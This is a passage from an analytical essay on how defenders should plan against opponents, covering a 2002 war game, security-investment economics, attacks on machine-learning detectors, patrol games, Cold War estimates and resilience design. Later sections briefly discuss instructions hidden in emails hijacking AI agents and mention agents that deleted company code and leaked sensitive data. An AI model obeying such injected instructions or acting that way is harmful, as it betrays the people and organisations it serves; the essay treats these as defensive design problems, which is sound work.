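The studies worked best where technology dominated the result. An analyst who knew the accuracy and power of 50 or 100 missiles could predict with some confidence what they would do to ten unprotected French air bases. Ground war was much harder to predict because the result depends on terrain, training and morale, which vary from place to place and are difficult to measure. Wohlstetter knew of no convincing study of war between large armies. Before the 1967 war, published figures showed that the Arab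 states had nearly four times as many aircraft as Israel, but Israel won in six days. A planner who assumes that an opponent is competent is making an assumption about qualities such as training and morale, which these studies handled worst.

He also explained that the analysts reached these conclusions with fairly simple models and a great deal of arithmetic, using data on costs, fuel consumption, radar coverage and the number of sites the enemy would have to hit. They made little or no use of game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, despite what he called a legend that their conclusions came from it. To plan for a strong opponent, they worked out what that opponent could sensibly do and costed each possibility.

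### Millennium Challenge 2002

Analysts can assess only the attacks they think of. An exercise avoids this limit by putting someone who wants to win in command of the enemy's forces. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the largest joint experiment the United States had held, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and both live and simulated forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* puts the cost at $250 million. The American side, blue, was to test "rapid decisive operations" in an imaginary war in 2007. The opponent, red, was a state on the Gulf, and U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) identified the setting as Iran.

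Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded red. As The Spokesman-Review reports, he wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Defense Department declassified in 2024. In his account, blue's ships entered the Gulf before play began, and the exercise controllers barred red from interfering with them. Blue then sent a list of demands with a 27 July deadline. Red twice tried to open talks, without success, and concluded that an attack was coming whatever it did. It struck first, with ships, aircraft and missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024), red launched attacks from commercial ships and defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes.

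A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience judged that blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers reduced the toll to four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that they worked backwards from the fewest ships blue needed to continue. The simulation had also treated blue unfairly by not letting its missiles shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer discovered this, he removed every hit by air-launched missiles, which reduced blue's losses by one ship.

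Van Riper describes a case of what Wohlstetter would have called a Western-preferred strategy. The exercise staff assumed that once blue destroyed red's communications, red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. But red knew about American eavesdropping, so it sent its most sensitive messages by courier, used flashing lights from airfield towers to direct aircraft, and gave its units broad orders they could follow without further contact. The staff dropped their assumption only after detailed briefings.

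From the start, red could not begin major attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning, because the controllers lacked staff for a full night shift. Under a revised rule, red forces would not initiate combat on land at night "but Blue may". On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landings, which live troops had to carry out on schedule. One message that day ordered red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. If that did not work, the controllers would turn the units off.

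From then on, the controllers scripted more and more of the war. They refused red permission to use chemical weapons. When blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers made the defenders of two of them surrender. Blue's sensors could not find red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location each day until blue killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

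Joint Forces Command called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. But in its own post-mortem, the command conceded that the controllers had restricted red's play until they were scripting the end state, which guaranteed blue's victory. Van Riper and the command therefore largely agree about the scripting, but they disagree about what could still be learned from the exercise. Van Riper thought that any evaluation of the concepts based on the later results should allow for the fact that blue no longer faced a thinking enemy. An Air Force general who led blue's air component told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. If the controllers were deciding when those defences switched on their radars, this is weak evidence that the aircraft could do it in a war.

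Van Riper had lost command of his side and had reason to be angry, but in his report he is specific about dates and messages, and he rates some of the restrictions as minor. The controllers had a good reason to restore the ships. Thousands of live troops were waiting to practise, and they would have learned nothing about the later stages if the exercise had ended in its first days. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the exercise corrupted, which fits the events after 29 July better than the decision to restore the fleet. The command could have recorded the defeat as a result, restarted the war and let red go on trying to win.

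Even the first days of the exercise show only what one unusually well-informed opponent could do. Van Riper had spent his career in the American armed forces and knew how they fought. When the United States invaded Iraq less than a year later, the Iraqi army attempted nothing comparable, and American troops took Baghdad in about three weeks. The National Security Archive's account nevertheless describes red's methods as foreshadowing the difficulties the United States met in Iraq and in later wars.

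## The case for designing against the likely opponent

The Iraqi army that American troops fought in 2003 was much weaker than the opponent Van Riper had played the year before. Critics of competitive realism think most real opponents are similarly weaker than the ones imagined in exercises. They want designers to work out who is likely to attack and build for that opponent. Protection costs money and makes systems harder to use, and most attackers take the easiest route that works. Real opponents also have budgets, habits and bureaucracies that analysts can study.

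The likely opponent may still be a strong one. A bank, for example, may well conclude that it faces able and well-organised thieves. These critics reject only the minimax rule.

### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the best-known model of how much a firm should spend. The firm holds some information, such as a list of customers. Someone attacks it with probability *t*, the attack succeeds with probability *v* if the firm buys no extra protection, and a success costs the firm λ dollars. Gordon and Loeb write *L* for *t*λ, so the firm's expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z* dollars on protection, the attack's chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm should choose the *z* that makes this as large as possible:

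[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

A firm's net benefit from spending on defense is the reduction in expected loss minus the amount it spends. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

To get a number, the firm needs a formula for *S*. One of the two that Gordon and Loeb examine is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. The best amount to spend is then

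*z** = [(*v*βα*L*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

In their example, *L* is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. If *v* is 0.5, then *v*βα*L* is 2, its square root is 1.41421, and the firm should spend $41,421. (They print *v* as 0.52, but their answer fits 0.5.)

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $41,421 | 35% | $141,421 | $182,842 |
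| $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $50,000 | $350,000 |

A firm that spends $100,000 halves its risk but is no better off than if it had done nothing. If *v* had started at 0.25 or less, the firm should have bought no extra protection.

Gordon and Loeb's second formula, *S* = *v*^(α*z*+1), describes information that becomes very expensive to protect when it is very exposed. With the same α and *L*, extra protection is worth buying only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts know about the plan that watching all of them would cost more than it saved. A designer who always strengthens the weakest point would pay for that monitoring anyway.

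For both formulas, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The source of this number is easiest to see in a related case, where every extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by the same proportion, so that *S* = *v*e^(−*kz*). The best amount to spend is then ln(*kvL*)/*k*. With *x* = *kvL*, this is a fraction ln(*x*)/*x* of the expected loss, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. When *x* is smaller, protection is too weak to be worth much money, and when *x* is larger, a smaller fraction of the expected loss buys enough of it.

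The bound assumes that the firm faces a single threat and already has some protection, so buying more involves no start-up cost. It also assumes that each dollar helps, but less than the one before. The firm is assumed to care only about average losses, so Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They left open whether the bound applied to every formula that met their conditions.

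Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit does not hold in general. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives formulas for which a firm should spend up to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. Suppose a firm expects to lose $200,000, and spending on protection reduces the risk at a nearly steady rate until the risk disappears at $190,000. The firm should then spend almost all of the $190,000. Willemson adds that nobody has shown that either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes a real system. The 37% figure is therefore a poor budget rule, but the argument for comparing the price of protection with the loss it prevents does not depend on it.

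### Claims that nobody can refute

Security specialists often justify a measure by telling people that they are not secure without it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no evidence could count against such a claim. Refuting it would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that no one has broken into it yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This does not refute the claim that a longer password is necessary, because someone could still break in tomorrow. Specialists can therefore keep adding to the list of necessary measures as they learn of attacks, with no observation that would justify removing one.

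Claiming only that a measure improves security doesn't help much. If people who adopt the measure suffer as many thefts as people who don't, its supporters can say that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers have not yet needed the route that the measure blocks. Either reply may be correct, so Herley asks supporters to specify in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, since supporters can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

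Herley also points out that a successful attack will show a designer that he underestimated what attackers can do, but no observation of his own system will show him that he overestimated it, so he will go on maintaining protection he doesn't need.

Users bear much of the burden. A person with 100 accounts who follows the advice to give each a different random password of modest strength (40 bits) has to remember 4,000 random bits, plus about 525 more to match passwords to accounts. That is equivalent to memorising 1,362 digits of π. Herley found no organisation that supported its password rules with evidence of better outcomes. He also cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to users mattered most. Most users seem to ignore long lists of advice in no particular order.

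Herley is less worried about measures that take effort only once, such as proving a protocol secure, so his argument barely weakens the case for cryptographers assuming the worst. He also accepts that the owner of a very valuable target may be unwilling to leave out any defence. His argument gives designers a reason to demand better evidence for burdensome precautions, but a claim that nobody can test may still be true, so they still have to decide what to do when there is no evidence.

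In *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014), then a researcher at Microsoft, made fun of the same habits. He complained that security researchers studied remote attacks on pacemakers when they could have been helping people choose good passwords. He reduced threat models to two, "Mossad or not-Mossad", after the Israeli intelligence service. In his account, a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough against anyone but the Mossad, which will win whatever its target does. He joked that its agents would replace the target's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium, and his mock defences included magical amulets and moving into a submarine.

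Many organisations worry about opponents who are much more capable than a sender of junk email and much less capable than the Mossad, a group the joke leaves out. A moderately expensive defence may work against them. Even an intelligence service has a limited number of agents, so it can read a million people's messages if this requires only a computer, but it can't send agents to swap a million phones. Encryption may therefore protect almost everyone else even if it would not save the service's chief target. Mickens is right that a threat model should affect what the designer builds. If he can do nothing about an opponent with any defence he could afford, including that opponent won't help him choose between designs.

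### What attackers of machine-learning systems did

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning often assume a sophisticated attacker who uses the model's *gradients* to find changes to an input that will mislead it. Gradients show how each small change to the input would alter the output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks.

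Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case of an attacker using gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its working detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector had been unsure about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. The great majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found decades-old tricks that still worked.

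A working system also contains more than a model. Facebook's spam filter, another of their cases, had several layers that mixed machine learning with other methods. The first layers were meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that test thousands of variations. Because the filter responded after a delay and drew on several layers, a spammer would have had trouble telling which change had helped.

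The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, without seeing how the detector worked. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure the resources an attack takes by the number of attempts, which leaves out the time skilled people spend on it. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

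Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are valuable, because such attackers are more common. But their evidence about rarer, more knowledgeable attackers is weaker. A page designed with gradients is meant to make the detector classify it as harmless with high confidence, so a successful one would not be among the pages classified with low confidence. An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

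These observations also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they describe filters that criminals wanted to get past. Later work has repeated the conclusion more than it has tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it in discussing software that detects network intruders, but reports no new incidents. Real attackers of such software have no access to the model's gradients and few chances to test their traffic against it, so the paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little there to justify the resources they need. Jia, writing for the security company ReliaQuest, reports that criminals who use AI in their attacks mostly add it to familiar methods to save time and effort. This is consistent with the view that attackers limit their effort, though it concerns attacks made with AI, not attacks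 on AI.

### Patrols and imperfect attackers

Game theorists have studied how a defender should plan for an attacker who watches before he strikes. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a patrol schedule, then the attacker observes it and chooses a target. The schedule is random, so the attacker can learn how often the patrol visits each place but not where it will be today.

Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals, A and B. In this made-up example, an attacker gains 6 at A or 4 at B if the patrol is at the other terminal, and nothing if he meets the patrol. The airport would lose 2 from an attack at A and 20 from one at B. If the patrol is at A with probability *p*, the attacker can expect to gain 6(1 − *p*) at A and 4*p* at B, so he prefers A as long as *p* is below 0.6.

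If the attacker calculates perfectly, the airport should set *p* just below 0.6. He will then attack A, where the patrol will probably stop him and a successful attack does little harm. The airport's expected loss is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. But the two targets look almost equally good to him, and an attacker who makes a small mistake will choose B, which the patrol mostly neglects.

| Time the patrol spends at A | Loss if he attacks A | Loss if he attacks B | Perfect attacker | Attacker who tosses a coin |
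|---|---|---|---|---|
| just under 60% | 0.8 | 12 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| about 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The first schedule, which is designed for a perfect attacker, does eight times worse against a clumsy one. It exploits the difference between the perfect attacker's gain, which he pursues, and the airport's loss. The third schedule is the minimax choice, which minimizes the airport's worst loss over everything the attacker might do. The airport loses 1 more with this schedule if he turns out to be perfect. Planning for a perfect attacker is safe in games where his gain always equals the defender's loss, because the minimax schedule is then also the best one against him, and his mistakes can't leave the defender worse off than expected.

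Researchers have tested such schedules on people who played the attacker. In *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, Pita and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games in four settings based on a system that scheduled security at Los Angeles International Airport. They also varied how much the players could observe the defender, using four levels. One schedule allowed for imprecise choices and for people's tendency to assume that all options are equally likely when they have seen little. The defender did significantly better with this schedule than with existing methods that assumed attackers would respond perfectly. Yang and colleagues (2011) improved on this with a model in which people sometimes choose worse targets, but less often the worse the target is.

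*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen et al., 2013) reports a larger test, with 547 subjects and 11,102 games. A schedule based on a model of how people weigh targets beat both the perfect-attacker schedule and a more cautious one that used no such model. The security intelligence experts among the subjects chose more rationally than the ordinary subjects recruited online, but the schedule built for fallible attackers still did better against them than the one built for perfect attackers.

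These experiments are the most direct comparisons of the two ways of planning, and they favour studying the opponent. But they were games in which the researchers set the value of each target and the players had little at stake. A gang that watches an airport for months can discuss its choice, rehearse and correct its mistakes, so it may be closer to the perfect attacker than the players were.

### A slower Soviet Union

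American strategists argued over the same question during the Cold War. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, by the historian Kyle Balzer in The Strategy Bridge, describes how analysts in the 1950s who lacked information about Soviet forces often assumed that the Soviet Union would do what the United States would have done in its place. In 1955 they predicted almost 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, and they later predicted that Soviet factories would make 500 long-range missiles a year, a rate based on American industry. Photographs from reconnaissance aircraft and satellites eventually revealed a small and primitive force, which the Soviet leadership kept at low readiness. The photographs could correct the exaggerated estimates only because bombers and missile sites are large and stay in one place, and Herley's password users have no similar way to correct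 theirs.

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, thought the United States and the Soviet Union were caught in a cycle of action and reaction. If the United States sought an advantage, the Soviet Union would respond with a well-chosen countermove. In *Knowing Your Enemy*, Balzer (2024) argues that McNamara "imagined an agile opponent" who could ignore economic limits and the years it takes to develop a weapon. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense himself, made this objection at the time. According to Balzer, Schlesinger thought McNamara's picture left out how slowly arms responses happen and the opportunities the Soviets missed because of budgets and bureaucracies.

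Schlesinger learned much of this from Andrew Marshall, a colleague at RAND. Marshall and Joseph Loftus had studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending and found that the Soviet Union was competing in its own way. Germany's invasion in 1941 had left Soviet leaders preoccupied with attack from the west and from the air. Air defence was a separate and very influential service, and from 1945 to the early 1960s it received more money than the forces meant for long-range nuclear attack. Until 1960 the army controlled the country's missiles, and it had little interest in missiles that could reach America.

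In 1973 Schlesinger made Marshall the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. A *net assessment* compares how two sides' forces are likely to perform against each other, given how each side thinks, spends and organises itself. It also looks for areas in which one side has a lasting advantage. Marshall wanted to steer the competition into those areas. For instance, if the United States built accurate missiles and bombers that flew under Soviet radar, Soviet leaders would probably spend still more on air defence, leaving less for weapons that threatened America. They did keep air defence above 15% of military spending throughout the Cold War, but it is hard to say how much American policy contributed, since they were already spending heavily on it before anyone in Washington tried to encourage them.

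McNamara expected an agile opponent that would cancel out any American gain, so he limited the United States to 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-based long-range missiles and cut several new weapons. He hoped the Soviet Union would see the same logic and stop too. Instead, it passed the American number of land-based missiles in 1969, and by 1975 it had 1,572 on land and 815 in submarines. A Russian official later attributed the build-up to "a kind of internal arms race" within the Soviet defence industry.

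This history supports Schlesinger on how the Soviet Union made decisions, though both of Balzer's accounts are sympathetic to him. It gives less support for relying on an opponent to be slow, because the Soviet Union neglected long-range missiles for years, then created a separate service for them and overtook the United States within a decade. Wohlstetter had complained that planners imagined an enemy who attacked in whatever way suited the planners, and Schlesinger complained that they imagined one who thought as they did. Both wanted planners to study the actual enemy, which took Marshall and his colleagues decades and access to secret intelligence. Few companies could study the people who might attack their AI systems that closely.

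### When the opponent chooses the weakest target

Competitive realists can answer much of this by pointing out that estimates of likelihood usually come from past attacks, which show what opponents chose to do against the defences of the time. If every burglar in a street has come in through a window because the doors were locked, the police record will contain no burglaries through doors. If a householder decided from this record that he didn't need a lock and removed it, burglars would soon start using his door. Brown and Cox's invented record of attacks misled the defender's experts in a similar way.

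The same applies to attackers of machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that a real attacker uses the easiest strategy that works. They found that decades-old tricks still got past modern detectors, so few attackers had any reason to compute gradients. If a company blocks the old tricks, the next easiest attack may be one that nobody has recorded yet.

Gordon and Loeb's model shows how much the difference can cost, because it holds the probability of attack fixed whatever the firm does. In their example *L* was $400,000, which could mean a loss of $800,000 and an even chance of attack. Suppose that thieves compare firms, always attack those that spend less than $100,000 on protection, and attack the others half the time. A firm that follows the formula and spends $41,421 will face certain attack, and its total cost will be about $324,000, not the $183,000 it expected. Had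 it spent $100,000, its total cost would have been $200,000. This advantage depends partly on other firms being less careful. If they all spend $100,000, the thieves will have to rank them some other way, and part of the money will be wasted.

Those who design for the likely opponent can partly account for adaptation. Herley points out that adapting usually takes attackers money or effort, and that probability estimates become useful once the analyst sets realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources. The patrol schedules of Yang and Nguyen already do something like this, since they rely on predictions of how attackers will respond to each possible schedule rather than on counts of where they attacked last time. A firm could likewise ask what its likely opponents would do after it changed its defences, and spend accordingly.

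Predicting what an opponent will do requires evidence about how he responds, and the prediction becomes outdated when he learns something new or someone else replaces him. A company that runs a chatbot may not hear of a new attack until thousands of people have copied it.

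## The case for systems that keep working after a successful attack

A company that can't predict its attackers, and may hear of new attacks late, can plan for some attacks to succeed. Advocates of resilience argue that an opponent with more money and time than the defender will get in sooner or later, so designers should limit what the opponent gains from each success and keep the most important work going. They still want prevention, but they don't want designers to depend on it.

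### Five hundred attempts

If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). If the defender makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, the attacker's chance over 500 attempts is still 39%. Reducing it to 5% requires making each attempt about a hundred times less likely to work than at first, and the attacker can cancel that improvement by trying a hundred times as often. This may take little effort if a program makes the attempts.

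Attempts are seldom independent, though. Suppose instead that one system in ten has a flaw that lets through a tenth of all attempts, and the other nine have no flaw. A single attempt on a random system still has a 1% chance of working. But the chance that at least one of 500 attempts on the same system works is only about 10%, because the attacker almost certainly gets in if the flaw is there and never does otherwise. But he may also learn from each failure what to change, which improves his chances.

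Detection can help the defender a great deal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each failure carries a 5% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. But a rich opponent can come back under another name. With five identities that the defender can't connect, the opponent's chance rises to about 60%.

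If one attempt in 100 succeeds and each attempt costs $1,000, a success costs $100,000 on average. That would deter a thief who expects to make $50,000, but not a state that would pay millions. Defenders therefore have the most reason to expect a breach when attempts are cheap and hard to trace, or when the opponent cares little about the cost.

### Six tiers of attacker

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, made a version of this argument to the US military in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The report came out of an 18-month study and divides attackers into six tiers by skill and resources.

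| Tier | What the attackers can do | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use attack tools that other people wrote | Ordinary defences, properly carried out |
| II | Write their own tools to exploit publicly known flaws | The same |
| III | Find and exploit flaws that nobody else knows about | Defences, plus measures to limit the consequences |
| IV | Do this in large, well-funded criminal or state teams | The same |
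| V | Plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery | Deterrence as well as defence |
| VI | Combine this with spies, bribery and military force, in many operations at once | The same |

The Board concluded that nobody could fully defend military systems against attackers in the top two tiers, which it limited to a few countries such as the United States, China and Russia. In one of its examples, sixteen typewriters with a hidden Soviet device reached American diplomatic offices in Moscow and Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The device replaced a metal bar and transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of it only because an allied intelligence service told them. Even then, about 25 engineers with X-ray equipment worked six days a week to find it. A modern processor is far more complicated than a typewriter and would be much harder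 to search.

The Board judged that protecting every system against such opponents was neither feasible nor affordable. It proposed to protect the nuclear forces first, along with a small set of conventional ones. The air force might, for instance, pick 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, cut them off from the ordinary networks and give them no other duties. These aircraft would be slightly less capable than the rest in normal times, because they would lose the benefits of the shared network, but far more capable during a serious computer attack. Even this limited protection would cost more than $500 million a year, more than the upper estimates for the study's other five recommendations combined.

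In effect, the proposal applies minimax to a small force and plans for weaker opponents everywhere else. Limiting the strongest assumption to a few things makes it practical, much as cryptographers limit what must stay secret to a short key. A company could do the same by identifying the few functions it can't do without. But the proposal also relies on the threat of retaliation, ultimately with nuclear weapons, and a company has nothing comparable.

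### Limiting what an attacker gains

Current American guidance on resilience also assumes that the opponent will get in. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021), a NIST publication, assumes that attackers will breach the defences and stay for a long time, so it calls for systems that can continue essential functions in a degraded state. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), NIST's guidance on network access, likewise assumes that an attacker is already inside. Under *zero trust*, an organisation trusts nobody merely for being on its own network.

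Rose and colleagues compare older networks to an airport, where passengers go through one security check and then mix freely in the boarding area. An attacker who gets past the outer defences of such a network can move around it without further checks. Zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, so that getting past one opens only a small area.

This kind of separation would be useful for AI agents that read text from strangers. One copy of a model could read incoming emails and pass only an order number and a category to a second copy, which can open customers' accounts. Instructions hidden in an email would then never reach the copy with access. But the second copy couldn't use anything else in the email either, including details that might have helped the customer.

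Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access it needs for the task at hand. Rose and colleagues apply it to software as well as people, so it covers AI agents. Suppose a shop's agent can pay refunds of up to $200 each and $5,000 a day. Someone who hijacks the agent for three days can take at most $15,000, whereas with the shop's banking password he could empty the account. He can still misuse the access the agent has, and the hijacked agent still presents valid credentials, so Rose and colleagues also call for continual monitoring of behaviour. Their guidance doesn't extend to anonymous members of the public, because an organisation can't impose its internal rules on them. The company behind a public chatbot can therefore restrict what the chatbot does much more easily than it can restrict who uses it.

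Such a network can be built from commercially available technology, and NIST later built 19 examples with 24 collaborators. Their ability to build these networks is not evidence of how the networks would fare against a top-tier opponent.

A designer can also use diverse components, so that an attack that works on one may fail on another. The *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid* (2021), published by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists diversity among its techniques. In an AI system, a second model could check the first one's decisions, but a program with fixed rules would often be a better choice because it is less likely to fail under the same attack. For example, a program that blocks payments above $1,000 to new accounts will block them however persuasive the request is.

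A manual fallback lets people do essential work without the system. The Board asked for emergency back-up procedures and for simplified operating systems held in reserve. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first would need staff who can make that decision from paper notes, and a switch that turns off the model without also taking patient records offline. Armed forces similarly need AI that keeps running when it loses its link to headquarters.

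Recovery means returning the system to a state its owner trusts. The owner of an AI system would keep dated copies of the model weights, the training data and any memory that agents have built up, in a place the running system can't alter. If an attacker poisoned the data before the oldest copy was made, restoring that copy brings back the poisoned data.

Regular resets also help against attacks that nobody has noticed. Suppose an attacker has to pass three barriers, and each attempt on a barrier has a 1% chance of success. If he keeps every foothold he gains, he needs 300 attempts on average. If the defender restores the whole system after every 50 attempts, he has about a 1.4% chance of passing all three barriers between resets, and needs about 3,600 attempts on average. This assumes that he learns nothing from earlier rounds. If he remembers how he passed the first barrier, he will soon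 pass it again unless the defender has also repaired the flaw.

The owner should rehearse recovery as well as plan it. The Board looked in government, business and universities for a metric that would predict a system's resilience, and found none. It advised the military to record how long it takes to detect a break-in and to restore a lost system. A company can test its recovery by switching off its model on a working day and timing how long staff take to resume work. This gives resilience an advantage over the security measures that Herley criticised as impossible to refute.

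Resilience is also useful if no opponent ever attacks. Ross and colleagues define almost all their general techniques to cover fires and floods as well as attacks. The exceptions are deception and unpredictability, which help only against someone who is trying to understand the system. Accidents with AI are already common enough to matter. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, mentions agents that deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information. He argues that the value of AI is what remains after subtracting the cost of such incidents, so a firm or country that adopts AI later but handles incidents better could overtake one that adopted it first. He supports this with hypothetical scenarios, not measurements, and writes mostly about accidents and misuse. Still, a firm that expects accidents has a reason to buy fallbacks and backups even if it doesn't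 know how likely a state is to attack it.

### Making attacks cost more than they bring in

Another argument for tolerating some breaches is that a defender can win by making each attack use more resources than it yields. Wohlstetter's bomber bases favored the attacker, since they cost far more than the missiles that could destroy them. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) try to shift the advantage to the defender with *honeypots*, decoy computers that exist only for intruders to break into and waste time exploring.

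Their measure, the Deception Exchange Rate, divides the effort that attackers waste by what the defender spends:

rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*B*ᵢ / (shared equipment + records kept for each attacker + AI computing + human oversight + risk)

Here *B*ᵢ is the effort that attacker *i* wastes and *w*ᵢ is how much he matters to the defender. Defenders can't measure this effort directly, so Cantelli-Forti and colleagues estimate it from four things: how long the attacker stays, how many commands he types, how often he returns and how complex his uploaded files are. They divide each by the highest value observed and take a weighted average. They scale the defender's costs in the same way. The result depends on the chosen weights, so defenders can use it to compare decoys but not to show that they are winning.

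To decide whether an attacker will carry on, they use a second formula:

expected gain = *pqV* − *C*

An attacker expects to gain *pqV* − *C*, where *V* is what the target is worth to him, *p* is the chance he thinks he has of reaching it, *q* is how confident he is that what he finds will be genuine and useful, and *C* is the cost of the operation. In an invented example, *V* is $1 million, *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.9 and *C* is $50,000. He expects to gain $40,000, so he attacks. Decoys then reduce *p* to 0.05 and *q* to 0.6 and raise *C* to $60,000, so he expects to lose $30,000 and should stop. If the target were worth $100 million to him, he would still expect to gain $2.94 million despite the decoys, and the defender would have to make the operation about fifty times as expensive to deter him.

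Cantelli-Forti and colleagues concede that deception can only delay an opponent and reveal his methods if he puts an almost unlimited value on the target. It is more likely to deter opportunists and automated mass attacks. The cost-exchange argument is therefore weakest against the strong opponents who are the main reason for expecting a breach. The defender also has to choose between wasting an attacker's time, which requires a convincing decoy, and scaring attackers away, for which he may want them to suspect that everything is a decoy.

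Their design would give each returning attacker the same fake system he left, with his stolen passwords and planted files still in place. The version they tested didn't yet do this. It combined Cowrie, a honeypot program that answers common commands, with a language model that invented replies to the rest. Over several rounds of changes, they cut the model's usage from about 13,100 to 4,900 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per session, and the number of calls to it from ten to four.

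The paper also compared five openly available models. One gave plausible replies to about 97% of commands when tested alone, but only to about 57% inside the honeypot, where Cowrie had already handled the easy commands. Some models printed their own reasoning on the screen, with phrases such as "The user wants to", so any intruder would know he was talking to a machine. Filters and stricter instructions raised the model that had dropped to 57% to about 100% on a set of thirteen commands.

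The saving covers only what the defender spends. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues didn't measure how much effort real attackers waste or test the decoy on anyone trying to expose it. An automatic check, not a human judge, decided which replies were plausible. If the cheaper decoy made intruders leave 63% sooner, the defender would waste no more of their time for the same money than before. The researchers add that a decoy with a good memory and no AI might do as well for less money.

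### Unused fallbacks, shared flaws and losses that nobody can undo

A fallback gets worse if nobody uses it. The Board described exercises in which small *red teams*, people assigned to attack a system as an opponent would, disrupted American forces with tools that anyone could download. Typically the organisers had to restart without the intrusion to continue the exercise, so the troops practised with working computers and learned little about fighting without them. In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that all exercises include realistic computer attacks.

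AI may make the problem worse because companies often buy it to save labour. Suppose ten clerks each handled 50 cases a day, and the company kept two of them after installing an AI system. If the system fails, the two can handle 100 of the 500 cases, and fewer if they are out of practice. The company therefore needs to decide in advance which fifth of the work is essential, or pay for more clerks than it normally uses, an expense few managers will defend for long if nothing goes wrong.

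Redundant models can fail together. If three models vote on whether an input is safe, and each is wrong about 10% of attacks independently of the others, the majority is wrong about only 2.8%. If all three are wrong about the same attacks, the majority is wrong about 10%, and the two extra models add no protection. Models from different companies can share flaws because they may have been trained on much of the same text, and one may even have been trained on another's outputs. An opponent who knows about the vote will also look for inputs that fool all three. Ordinary computing has a similar weakness, since many of the military systems that the Board studied used the same processors.

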